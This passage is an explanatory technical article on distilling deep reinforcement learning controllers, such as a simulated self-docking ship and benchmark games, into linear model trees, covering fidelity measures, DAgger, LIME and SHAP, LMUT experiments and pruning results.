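# Explaining deep reinforcement learning robot controllers with model trees in real time

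## Learned robot controllers, model trees and what an explanation must do

Deep reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller by trial and error. The trained controller is a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the robot turned left rather than right. One remedy is a model tree, a type of decision tree that applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests to the robot's measurements and has a small formula at the end of each branch. Engineers fit the tree to recordings of what the network does, then run it beside the network to explain each action while the robot is moving.

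Machine learning researchers were fitting trees with linear formulas by the early 1990s, but applying them to learned robot controllers is recent. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) used such trees to approximate the neural network controller of a simulated ship that docks itself. They knew of no earlier work that had approximated a robot's neural network controller this way.

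### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the ship with its controller) observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward at each time step. The ship's state is nine numbers, including its position relative to the berth, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Its action is five numbers that set the thrusters. The reward is a number that is high near the berth and sharply negative on contact with the quay. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in robotics it is the controller.

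Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number just under 1, shrinks later rewards. For the ship, γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The value function Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It can therefore be used to measure how much a mistake reduces the expected return. A thruster angle that is wrong by ten degrees barely lowers Q in open water but may lower it a great deal one metre from the quay, even if the immediate reward is the same in both places.

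In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, or it computes Q and the agent takes the action with the highest value. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) describes the ship's policy network, which has two hidden layers of 400 neurons, or roughly 166,000 weights. When someone fits a tree to copy such a network, the network is called the teacher network and the fitting is called distillation.

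### Constant leaves and linear leaves

In a decision tree, a state starts at the root, and each internal node tests it and sends it left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Axis-aligned splits each compare one input with a threshold, so every leaf covers a box in the state space. Oblique splits each compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, which allows slanted boundaries but makes each test harder to read.

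The simplest leaves return a constant action. In *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021), this is the most common action among the leaf's training states if actions are discrete, and the mean action if they are continuous. For a toy vehicle on a straight road, the explanation from one leaf is that the vehicle accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045.

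A model tree puts a prediction formula in each leaf. In a linear model tree (LMT) the formula is linear, and the whole tree is the function

$$f(x)=\sum_{l}\,(w_l\cdot x+b_l)\prod_{n\in L(l)}\mathbf{1}\{x_{j(n)}<t_n\}\prod_{n\in R(l)}\mathbf{1}\{x_{j(n)}\ge t_n\}$$

The sum runs over the leaves l, each with its own weights w and constant b. Node n tests input j(n) against the threshold tₙ. L(l) contains the nodes at which the path to leaf l turns left, and R(l) those at which it turns right. The symbol **1** equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For any state, the product is 1 for exactly one leaf and 0 for the others, so f returns the value of that leaf's linear function.

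Suppose a controller corrects a heading error e with the rudder command u = clip(−2e, −1, 1), which is −2e limited to the range from −1 to 1. An LMT with splits at e = −0.5 and e = 0.5 reproduces it exactly with three leaves: u = 1 on the left, u = −2e in the middle and u = −1 on the right. At e = 0.3, the middle leaf is active and the command is −0.6. A constant leaf that must stay within 0.1 of the correct command can cover only 0.2 of the output range, so a tree with constant leaves needs ten of them to cover the range from −1 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.01 it needs a hundred, while the LMT still needs three.

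The jumps between a constant-leaf tree's outputs affect how a machine moves. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a network that balances a simulated pole on a cart into a constant-leaf tree at most seven levels deep. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But it chattered, rapidly switching the direction of the force where the network had pushed smoothly, and the pole swung between two angles instead of standing still. Linear leaves reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because an LMT's output can still jump when the robot's state crosses from one leaf's region into the next.

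Al-Tamari and Kadour also gave their tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. Axis-aligned tests on the two quantities separately can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. A single threshold on the sum is equivalent to an oblique split, so the tree stays shallow.

To grow a tree, a program starts with all the recorded states at the root, tries many tests, keeps the one that most reduces the error, and repeats the search on each part. The error measure has to suit the leaves. Potts and Sammut (2004) explain in *Incremental Learning of Linear Model Trees* that a constant-leaf tree should minimise the spread of outputs around their mean on each side of a split, whereas an LMT should minimise the squared distance from a fitted line or plane. An LMT therefore needs two regressions for every candidate split.

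Finding the best possible tree for a dataset is NP-complete and impractical for large datasets, so most programs build the tree greedily, choosing one split at a time. In the rudder example, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best first split for linear leaves is at e = 0, in the middle of the straight stretch, so the greedy program ends up with four leaves when three would be enough.

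### Explaining the network or replacing it

Most trees in this field are surrogates, meaning that the network stays in control and the tree only supplies explanations. The tree's explanation describes its own calculation, so it holds for the network only as far as the two calculations agree. Gjærum therefore states in the thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that the validity of the explanations depends on how similar the tree is to the network.

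A tree can match a network's outputs and still explain them wrongly. Suppose that in every recorded state the distance to the berth equals the distance to the nearest obstacle, as might roughly happen while a ship approaches a berth at the quay wall. A network that multiplies the berth distance by −2 and a tree that multiplies the obstacle distance by −2 then give the same output in every recorded state. The tree's explanation is wrong because the network uses the berth distance, but testing on those recordings cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires testing a state in which the two distances differ.

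If the tree replaces the network and steers the ship itself, the formula in the active leaf is the calculation that moved the thrusters, so an explanation read from it must be accurate. Gjærum and colleagues give this guarantee as the benefit of replacing the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make the general point that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. The formula may still be too long to follow, or may be a poor way to dock a ship. The tree must also control the robot well enough to be worth using, and in the docking tests the network outperformed the trees.

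### Measuring fidelity

The easiest way to test fidelity is to give the tree and the network the same recorded states and compare their outputs. For continuous actions, the usual measure is the mean absolute or mean squared difference. For discrete actions, it is action agreement, the share of states in which both choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures action agreement on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs.

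Such averages don't reflect which differences matter. If a thruster produces no force, its angle has no effect on the ship, yet a 60-degree error in that angle counts in full. Different combinations of thruster settings can also produce the same push. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force and turning moment that each set of actions would produce.

In a closed-loop test, the tree controls the robot, so each error affects later states. Researchers can then compare the tree's path with the network's from the same starting point, compare their rewards, or measure the share of runs that succeed. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for fitting rules to policies with continuous actions, reports the ratio of the surrogate's total reward to the network's and gives the mean squared error separately.

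Reporting output error and docking results separately is wise, because a tree can do well on one and badly on the other. Gjærum and colleagues show a run in which the docking tree reached the berth by a different but workable route, so its output error was large although the result was good. Close to a quay, a small difference in steering can also decide the outcome. In typical runs from their first docking study where the tree failed and the network succeeded, the two had steered very similarly, but the tree still touched an obstacle.

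The best way to evaluate a model tree depends on its job. If the tree will replace the network as the controller, reward and success rate matter most, along with signs of rough handling, such as chattering, that don't show up in the success rate. For a surrogate, which only explains the network, a more relevant measure is how far its outputs differ from the network's in the states the network actually encounters. A surrogate could complete the task by a different manoeuvre, and it would then be explaining something the network doesn't do.

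### Compounding error and DAgger

Recordings of a network controlling a robot contain only the states the robot reached under that network. When a tree fitted to these recordings controls the robot instead, a small error moves the robot slightly outside the recorded states, where the tree fits less well, so the next error is likely to be larger. The difference between the states used for fitting and those encountered in use is called distribution shift, and the growth of the errors is called compounding error.

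*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a copied policy can perform than its teacher. If the copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the copy's expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the copy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the copy would make one mistake on average along the teacher's path, but the bound is 1,000, equivalent to the maximum penalty at every step.

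Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a first student, for instance a tree.
2. Let the student control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, fit a new student, and return to step 2.

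The method runs for a set number of rounds and keeps the version that does best on validation. The data now include the student's mistakes and the actions the teacher would take to recover from them. Under the method's assumptions, the extra loss grows as uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is measured on states the student visits, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement is large when the teacher can recover quickly and disappears when a single mistake can't be corrected.

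Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. When they trained a steering rule only on a human player's laps, the kart kept falling off however many laps they recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 data points, the kart no longer fell off. DAgger suits distillation particularly well because a teacher network can label as many states as needed, while a human driver would tire.

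Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher network's actions while recording. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the recordings captured how the network saved it. They also describe VIPER, a tree-extraction algorithm that combines DAgger with the value function. VIPER penalises the tree in each state by the gap between the best available Q and the Q of the tree's chosen action, so the fit concentrates on states where a wrong choice greatly lowers the expected return.

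Robots with continuous actions are a harder case, because the T²ε argument rests on the probability of an exact match, and a tree will almost never match a thruster force to the last decimal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's own dynamics are stable. The instability comes from the feedback between the robot and an imperfect copy of its controller. A deviation that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule out this exponential growth. The proof's companion results suggest that recordings which cover the states well avoid it.

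A surrogate avoids much of this because its errors never reach the thrusters, so it encounters only the states that the network encounters. Distribution shift becomes a problem when strong wind or an unfamiliar harbour takes the network into states outside the recordings, which may be when an operator most wants an explanation.

### LIME and SHAP

Model trees are an alternative to two general methods that explain a network without copying all of it. Both methods produce feature attributions, which are numbers measuring how much each input contributed to an output.

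LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction at a time. For a numerical state, it generates many altered copies, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model with few inputs to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the network's behaviour near that state but may be wrong elsewhere.

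The size of the neighbourhood also matters. For the rudder controller at e = 0.3, a narrow neighbourhood gives the correct slope of −2. At e = 0.5, the altered copies fall evenly on either side of the corner, and the fitted slope is −1, which does not match the controller's slope anywhere. An exact LMT would return −2 or 0, depending on the side of the corner.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The method starts from the network's average output, reveals the inputs one after another, and credits each input with the change in expected output that it brings. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

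$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output given those inputs. The attributions and the average output add up to the actual output. Suppose a controller's command is u = −2e for every error e, and the average error is 0.1. At e = 0.3, the command is −0.6, which is the sum of the average command, −0.2, and the error's attribution, −0.4.

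Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula satisfies three reasonable requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and that the choice of v changes the answer. In their earlier docking paper, Gjærum and colleagues object that SHAP assumes independent inputs, which a robot's speed and position rarely are. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses conditional expectations and does not make this assumption, but common ways of estimating v do. The objection still matters in practice, because an estimate that mixes inputs freely will query the network about states no ship could be in.

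Both methods also need many queries for each explanation, and the resulting delay matters on a moving robot. An LMT doesn't need these queries because its active leaf already contains the coefficients.

### Two meanings of real time

For an engineer, "real time" usually means within the control period, the interval between one action and the next. The racing kart's controller updated its steering five times a second, which leaves 200 milliseconds for computation. A tree with fifteen levels, eight inputs and five outputs needs far less time than that, because it makes at most fifteen comparisons and forty multiplications. A tree that controls the robot has to meet this deadline, while one that only explains can miss it without endangering the ship, though its explanation will then describe an earlier state.

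For an operator on a ship's bridge, "real time" means soon enough to understand the situation and intervene. Gjærum and colleagues distinguish the operator from the developer, who can study a simulated run at leisure. The operator has little time and other displays to watch, and a mistake may cause damage or injury. Forty attributions refreshed five times a second meet the engineer's timing requirement but are useless to an operator, who cannot read them that fast, and a faster algorithm would not help.

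### How much of a tree a person can follow

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and writers who call decision trees transparent often don't say which they mean. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

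The docking papers follow a later version by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In this version, every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, and algorithmic transparency means that mathematical analysis can fully explore the model. A finished LMT easily meets this definition because it is a piecewise linear function. It only partly meets Lipton's definition, because the regression in each leaf is well understood but the greedy search for splits is not guaranteed to find the best tree.

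An LMT with readable inputs is decomposable at any size, but it is simulatable only if it is small enough, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees. Lipton distinguishes two sizes of a tree, its total number of nodes and the length of one path from root to leaf, and notes that the first can grow much faster than the second. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies* have about 1,800 leaves at depth 15, so an auditor can check the up to fifteen tests behind one decision but can't hold all the possible outcomes in mind. Lipton warns that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

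## Linear model U-trees fitted to deep Q-networks

The use of trees with linear leaves to explain deep reinforcement learning began with simple games. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) introduced the approach in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, where they fitted such trees to deep Q-networks, which output one Q-value for each available action. They knew of no earlier work that had copied a deep network's Q-function into a readable model. Later researchers have changed much of their method.

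A U-tree is a tree that represents a Q-function and grows as new data arrive from the environment. Earlier versions had a constant in each leaf. Liu and colleagues used a linear function instead and named the result the linear model U-tree (LMUT). An LMUT has a separate tree for each action. In Cart Pole, a benchmark version of the pole-balancing task, one tree estimates the value of pushing the cart left and another the value of pushing it right. Both take the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs. If the LMUT controls the cart, it computes both values and takes the action with the larger one.

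### Collecting data and growing the trees

Liu and colleagues collected data in two ways. In Experience Training, they saved the state-action pairs from the network's whole training run, then used the finished network to compute each pair's Q-value. Active Play required only the finished network, which played the game while they recorded each state, action, reward, next state and Q-value. All the actions were random at first, and the random share then fell to zero.

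The random actions widen the range of recorded states, much as added noise did in Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole experiment. But unlike in DAgger, the tree never chooses actions during data collection, so the recordings can lack the states that its own mistakes would lead to.

The trees grow batch by batch:

1. Send each recorded state down the tree for its action, and store it at the leaf it reaches.
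2. At each leaf, adjust the weights by stochastic gradient descent, a series of small steps that reduce the squared difference between the leaf's output and the network's Q-value.
3. If this improves a leaf too little, try possible splits and choose the one that leaves the least variance in Q-values on its two sides.
4. Give both new leaves their parent's weights, adjust these on each leaf's own data, and continue with the next batch.

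The quality of the linear fit thus determines when a leaf splits, and the variance of the Q-values determines where. Potts and Sammut advised using variance only for constant leaves, and it can place splits badly for linear ones. Suppose the Q-value falls in proportion to the pole's tilt on either side of upright, so that its graph is an upside-down V. Two linear leaves split at the peak would reproduce it exactly, but that split doesn't reduce the variance at all because both halves contain the same Q-values. With tilts spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance test instead splits at about 0.62 or −0.62, and the tree needs more leaves. Liu and colleagues chose the test partly for speed, because its running time grows in proportion to the amount of data, while a rival test's grows with the square.

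### Q-value error and game scores

The tests used three games. In Mountain Car, a car must reach a hilltop, and the score drops by one point per time step to a minimum of −200. In Cart Pole, the score is the number of time steps the pole stays up. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies between pipes, and the inputs are images of 6,400 pixels each.

The baselines included CART, a standard program for building trees with constant leaves, and M5, which can build trees with constant or linear leaves. Both need the whole dataset at once. FIMT-AF, like LMUT, builds trees with linear leaves from a stream of data. In the table, Q-error is the mean absolute difference between the tree's Q-values and the network's, and the scores are averages over 100 games played by the tree. All rows except the first and last use Experience Training.

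| Model | Mountain Car: Q-error | Leaves | Score | Cart Pole: Q-error | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | – | – | −126.4 | – | – | 175.5 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 | 15.97 | 55,531 | 100.5 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 | 25.74 | 615 | 65.6 |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 | 19.06 | 155 | 50.0 |
| FIMT-AF | 2.760 | 3,917 | −197.2 | 31.78 | 4,538 | 37.3 |
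| LMUT | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 | 13.83 | 658 | 145.8 |
| LMUT, Active Play | 0.475 | 453 | −149.9 | 14.23 | 416 | 147.9 |

LMUT came closest to the network's score in every game, although its Q-values were often not the most accurate. In Flappy Bird, LMUT with Active Play scored 103.3, compared with the network's 123.4. In Mountain Car, M5 with linear leaves had less than half LMUT's error and far fewer leaves, but took about 24 more steps than LMUT to reach the hilltop.

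Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data. A network plays badly early in training, so its experience includes many poor situations that the finished network rarely encounters. M5 and CART fit all of this data equally, whereas LMUT fits recent data more closely. These batch-trained trees tended to choose bad actions at critical moments, such as when the pole was tilting fast.

Even LMUT's smaller trees have hundreds of leaves, including those for Mountain Car, a game with only two inputs. These trees are far too large for a person to simulate, so explanations have to come from summaries or single leaves.

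### Feature influence and rules

Liu and colleagues summarise a whole tree by scoring the influence of each input. For a node N that splits on input f, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_f^N=\left(1+\frac{w_{Nf}^2}{\sum_j w_{Nj}^2}\right)\left(\mathrm{var}_N-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{\sum_i n_i}\,\mathrm{var}_c\right)$$

The second bracket is the amount by which the split reduces the variance of the Q-values, where n_c is the number of data points in child node c. The first bracket multiplies that amount by up to two if f also has a large weight in the node's linear function. The influence of f is the sum of this product over all nodes that split on f.

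In Cart Pole, the pole's angle scored highest, at about 30,500, followed by the cart's velocity at about 8,100. In Mountain Car, velocity scored 377 and position 171. Liu and colleagues note that these rankings match the common understanding of the games. However, Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*, found pole angle the least important of the four Cart Pole inputs and ranked position above velocity in Mountain Car. Their trees and a direct analysis of their network both gave this order. The two groups used different networks and different measures, so both rankings may be right. Still, a ranking that looks sensible is weak evidence that a tree explains its network.

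The influence score also measures effects on Q-values, which differ from effects on the choice of action. A cart near the edge of the track has a low Q-value for both actions, so its position could have a large influence even if it never changed which action was better.

Each rule covers one region of the state space and lists the average Q-value of each action there. In one Mountain Car rule, the car is almost at a standstill on the left slope, and pushing right has the highest value, −29.4. In another, the car is climbing the left slope faster, and pushing left has the highest value, −25.2, because extra height gives it more speed for the run to the right. These rules are easy to follow, but they replace each leaf's linear function with an average. Subtracting one action's active linear function from the other's would give a more exact explanation. The difference is also linear, and its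 coefficients show how each input shifts the preference between the two actions.

### Copying Q-values and copying actions

A tree can closely approximate a network's Q-values and still choose a different action. Suppose the network assigns a Q-value of 50.0 to pushing left and 50.4 to pushing right. If the tree's estimate is 0.3 too high for left and 0.3 too low for right, it will push left, although both errors are under 1%. If both estimates are 10 too high, it will still push right. The tree is certain to choose the same action as the network only if each error is smaller than half the gap between the network's Q-values for the best and second-best actions. Average Q-error does not measure that gap or whether the errors cancel out.

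In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) had already compared three ways of training a new network to copy a deep Q-network (the teacher) on Atari games. In Breakout, networks that copied the Q-values reached 34% of the teacher's score, those that copied only the best action reached 78%, and those that copied probabilities computed from the Q-values with a softmax function reached 95%. Rusu and colleagues set the softmax to amplify small differences, so two actions whose Q-values differed by 0.02 would get probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The gaps between the methods depended on the game, and in Freeway all three matched the teacher almost exactly or slightly beat it.

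Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had the same problem with trees. Fitting Q-values alone gave small errors but low rewards, so they also scored each candidate tree on whether it ranked the actions correctly. Their trees have constant leaves and oblique splits on pairs of inputs. In Cart Pole, these trees reached the maximum score of 200 with 45 leaves, while LMUT used 416. The comparison isn't exact, because the LMUT figures come from the 2018 paper, whose teacher network scored 176, while theirs scored 195.

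A tree that copies Q-values can help explain a choice by showing how much worse the rejected action would have been, which a tree that copies only actions cannot do. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 17 works that use decision trees as surrogates, and only those of Liu and Jhunjhunwala copy Q-values.

Robots pose a further obstacle because their motor commands are usually continuous. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that finding the best continuous action from a Q-function requires an iterative optimisation at every time step. Limiting each joint to three settings avoids this, but a seven-joint arm then has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and LMUT would need a tree for each.

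Using the command as an extra input to a single tree doesn't help much either. Each leaf's Q-value would be linear in the command, and a sloping line has its maximum at one end. The tree would therefore always choose either an extreme command or one at the edge of a leaf's region. Continuous commands also make the choice sensitive to errors in Q. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, explain that if Q varies continuously with the action, some other action is always almost as good as the best one. Small Q-errors can then shift the command, and the resulting loss in value depends on how steeply Q falls away from its peak.

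Lillicrap and colleagues solved this by training a second network that outputs the command directly. A tree can copy that network's commands without search, as Gjærum and colleagues' docking trees do. The Q-function can still guide the fitting. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, fit linear functions to a network's actions and use its Q-function to find states where the copied actions have low value. They add regions there and assign each state to the region with the nearest reference point, instead of using a tree of tests.

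### Pruning and robustness

As a next step, Liu and colleagues suggested pruning, which removes branches that don't improve the predictions. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested pruning with Active Play data on Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed chain must swing up to a target height. They first had to change the algorithm because new leaves that started with their parent's weights performed very poorly. Green and Sheppard instead gave each new leaf small random weights and required a minimum amount of data before a split.

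Prepruning stops a leaf from splitting if its error is below a threshold. The 2018 paper didn't explain how to set this threshold, so Green and Sheppard added random noise to the network's Q-values and increased it until the network's score dropped. They used the mean square of the noise that the network could tolerate as the threshold. Postpruning happens after the tree is complete and works upwards from the leaves. It uses 30,000 new data points to compare each branch with the linear function stored at the node where the branch begins. If that function has a smaller error than all the leaves below it together, it replaces them.

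Green and Sheppard also used the tolerated noise to measure the network's robustness. For each game, they saved two networks with similar scores at different points in training and fitted trees to both. The network with more training was more robust in Mountain Car and Acrobot but less robust in Cart Pole. The table gives results without prepruning, and each arrow leads from the unpruned to the postpruned trees. Q-errors and scores are medians.

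| Game and teacher | Teacher's score | Leaves | Q-error | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, less robust | 500 | 121 → 64 | 3.30 → 1.20 | 19.4 → 17.3 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | 500 | 117 → 85 | 1.60 → 1.42 | 53.9 → 62.2 |
| Mountain Car, less robust | −146.5 | 196 → 153 | 140 → 131 | −200 → −200 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | −141.3 | 195 → 160 | 497 → 480 | −155.1 → −155.5 |
| Acrobot, less robust | −78.0 | 89 → 80 | 25.6 → 25.9 | −306 → −330 |
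| Acrobot, more robust | −75.0 | 90 → 73 | 21.2 → 20.7 | −352 → −247 |

Postpruning removed between about a tenth and a half of the leaves and either reduced the Q-error or left it about the same, but its effect on scores varied. Prepruning barely changed the size of the trees in Cart Pole and Acrobot. In Mountain Car, it cut the less robust teacher's trees from 196 to 122 leaves and raised their error from 140 to 158, without affecting the score. Green and Sheppard recommend skipping prepruning and testing both the unpruned and the postpruned tree on new data. Tree size is a harder problem for walking robots, where *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

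The network's robustness affected the trees' performance more than pruning did. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, trees fitted to the less robust network did no better than random actions, which score 21.4 and −200 respectively. Trees fitted to the more robust network did clearly better under all four combinations of pruning. In Acrobot, this was true of only two combinations. Green and Sheppard suggest that a tree's mistakes take the game into states where a less robust network never learned to act well. The evidence is limited because each game had only two networks, and the tree settings were tuned separately for each network.

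These results make the 2018 findings less encouraging. The best Cart Pole trees, which had both kinds of pruning, scored 74.9, while their teacher scored 500. Liu and colleagues' trees had scored 147.9, while their teacher scored 175.5. Green and Sheppard's limit of 500 steps per game doesn't explain the drop, because a high limit cannot lower a score. In Mountain Car, the trees fitted to the more robust network came close to the 2018 result.

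The new figures also strengthen Liu and colleagues' finding that Q-error poorly predicts how well a tree plays. In Mountain Car, only the trees with the larger errors reached the hilltop. With a loss of one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no true Q-value can be below −100. A difference of 140 or 497 therefore means that the network's values, the tree's values or both were outside the possible range.

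Neither study reports action agreement in the states the network visits, which is the more relevant figure for a surrogate.

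## An autonomous ship docking: building the tree and testing its fidelity

The docking ship is a harder case than the games because its network outputs five continuous commands at every step. In their first study, Gjærum and colleagues fitted a tree with 681 leaves to these commands. In a second study the same year, they changed the order in which the program searches for splits and got smaller trees with much lower errors.

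### The harbour, the ship and the network

The simulator models Trondheim harbour in Norway. A run starts up to 400 metres from the berth. The ship must approach, stop beside the quay and stay there, but it does not have to tie up. Two azimuth thrusters at the stern can each push with −70 to 100 kilonewtons (kN) and swivel from −90 to 90 degrees. A tunnel thruster in the bow pushes sideways with up to 50 kN in either direction. The five commands are therefore three forces and two angles.

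Two of the nine inputs give the distance to the berth, measured along and across the ship, and a third gives the difference between the actual and desired heading. Three more give the forward, sideways and turning velocities, and two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The last input shows whether the ship is touching an obstacle. It matters only in training, where contact carries a 600-point penalty and ends the run. The rewards for position and heading are at most 2.5 points each per step.

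Rørvik, a co-author of the first study, had trained the network for a master's thesis. At first the ship tended to avoid docking, because the reward penalised approaching obstacles and the quay is an obstacle. The final reward therefore includes a term for getting closer to the berth. Rørvik used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected but limits how far each update can change the policy. Training started from the results of easier tasks, such as holding the ship at a point, and took about six million steps.

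The simulation has no external forces such as wind or waves. Gjærum and colleagues note that such disturbances affect a ship most at low speed, so the results leave out one of the main difficulties of real docking. However, the simulation is stricter about contact than real docking. It enlarges the hull by 10% and treats any touch as a failure, although a gentle bump is usually acceptable in practice.

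### Why the network is nearly piecewise linear

The network computes its commands in three stages:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2),\qquad a=\tanh(W_3h_2+b_3)$$

Here x is the list of inputs, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two hidden layers, and a is the list of five commands, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The W's are weights and the b's are constants. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each neuron outputs either zero (off) or a weighted sum (on). As long as no neuron switches between off and on, everything before the tanh is a single linear function, so the network computes a = tanh(Ax + c) for some fixed A and c.

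An LMT has a similar form, but the match is imperfect. The tanh function is almost straight near zero (tanh(0.3) is 0.29) and flattens out towards −1 and 1, so a tree needs extra leaves to follow the bend in between. The boundaries between the network's regions are also hard to match. A neuron in the first layer switches where a weighted sum of all the inputs crosses zero, so its boundary is usually slanted, whereas an axis-aligned split tests only one input.

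Suppose the network changes its behaviour along the diagonal of a square whose sides are distance and speed, because a faster ship has to start braking further from the quay. One oblique split separates the two sides exactly. Axis-aligned splits have to cut the square into strips and give each strip its own threshold. With k equal strips, the tree assigns 1/(4k) of the square to the wrong side. Reducing that share to 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves, compared with two leaves for the oblique split.

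The loss of accuracy is smaller than this suggests, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. The linear functions on the two sides of a boundary give the same output at the boundary itself, so using the wrong one close to it causes only a small error.

Oblique splits also make a tree slower to build (Schöne, Kohlhase and Nelles, 2025, *Incorporation of structural properties of the response surface into oblique model trees*). Gjærum and colleagues avoided them for this reason and because they are harder to read.

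### Growing the first tree

Gjærum and colleagues adapted an open-source program for building model trees. Their version works as follows.

1. Start with all the recorded states at the root.
2. For each input, lay out a grid of evenly spaced thresholds from its lowest to its highest recorded value, and shift each threshold by a small random amount.
3. At each threshold, divide the states into two parts, fit linear functions to both by ordinary least squares, and add up the two errors. Keep the input and threshold with the lowest total.
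4. Choose a leaf and split it at its best threshold. The split must reduce the error and leave a minimum number of states on each side.
5. Find the best split for each of the two new leaves and return to step 4. Stop when the tree has the maximum number of leaves or no permitted split remains.

The thresholds in step 2 are

$$t_n=\min+(n+r)\,\frac{\max-\min}{N}$$

where N is the number of intervals in the grid and r is a random number between −0.02 and 0.02. A grid is much faster than testing every gap between neighbouring values, and the randomness produces a different tree each time, so the researchers can build several and keep the best. Taken literally, though, the formula moves a threshold by at most 2% of the grid spacing. With 20 intervals over 400 metres, that is 40 centimetres, which adds little to the search. Outliers can have a larger effect, because one extreme value stretches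 the grid and leaves fewer thresholds where most of the states lie.

The first study gives two different rules for choosing which leaf to split in step 4. In the text, the program splits the leaf whose error would fall the most. In the formula, it splits the leaf whose two parts would have the largest combined error after the split, with a random variation of up to 2%. If a split would reduce the error of leaf A from 10 to 9 and that of leaf B from 8 to 1, the program would split B under the first rule and A under the second. Gjærum and colleagues repeat the formula in their second study, but anyone rebuilding the trees should try both rules, because they can produce different trees when the number of leaves is limited.

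Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth lets the tree grow unevenly. Open water may need only a few leaves, while manoeuvres close to the quay need many. In the 681-leaf tree, the shallowest leaves are five splits below the root and the deepest are 15. A full tree of depth 15 would have 32,768 leaves.

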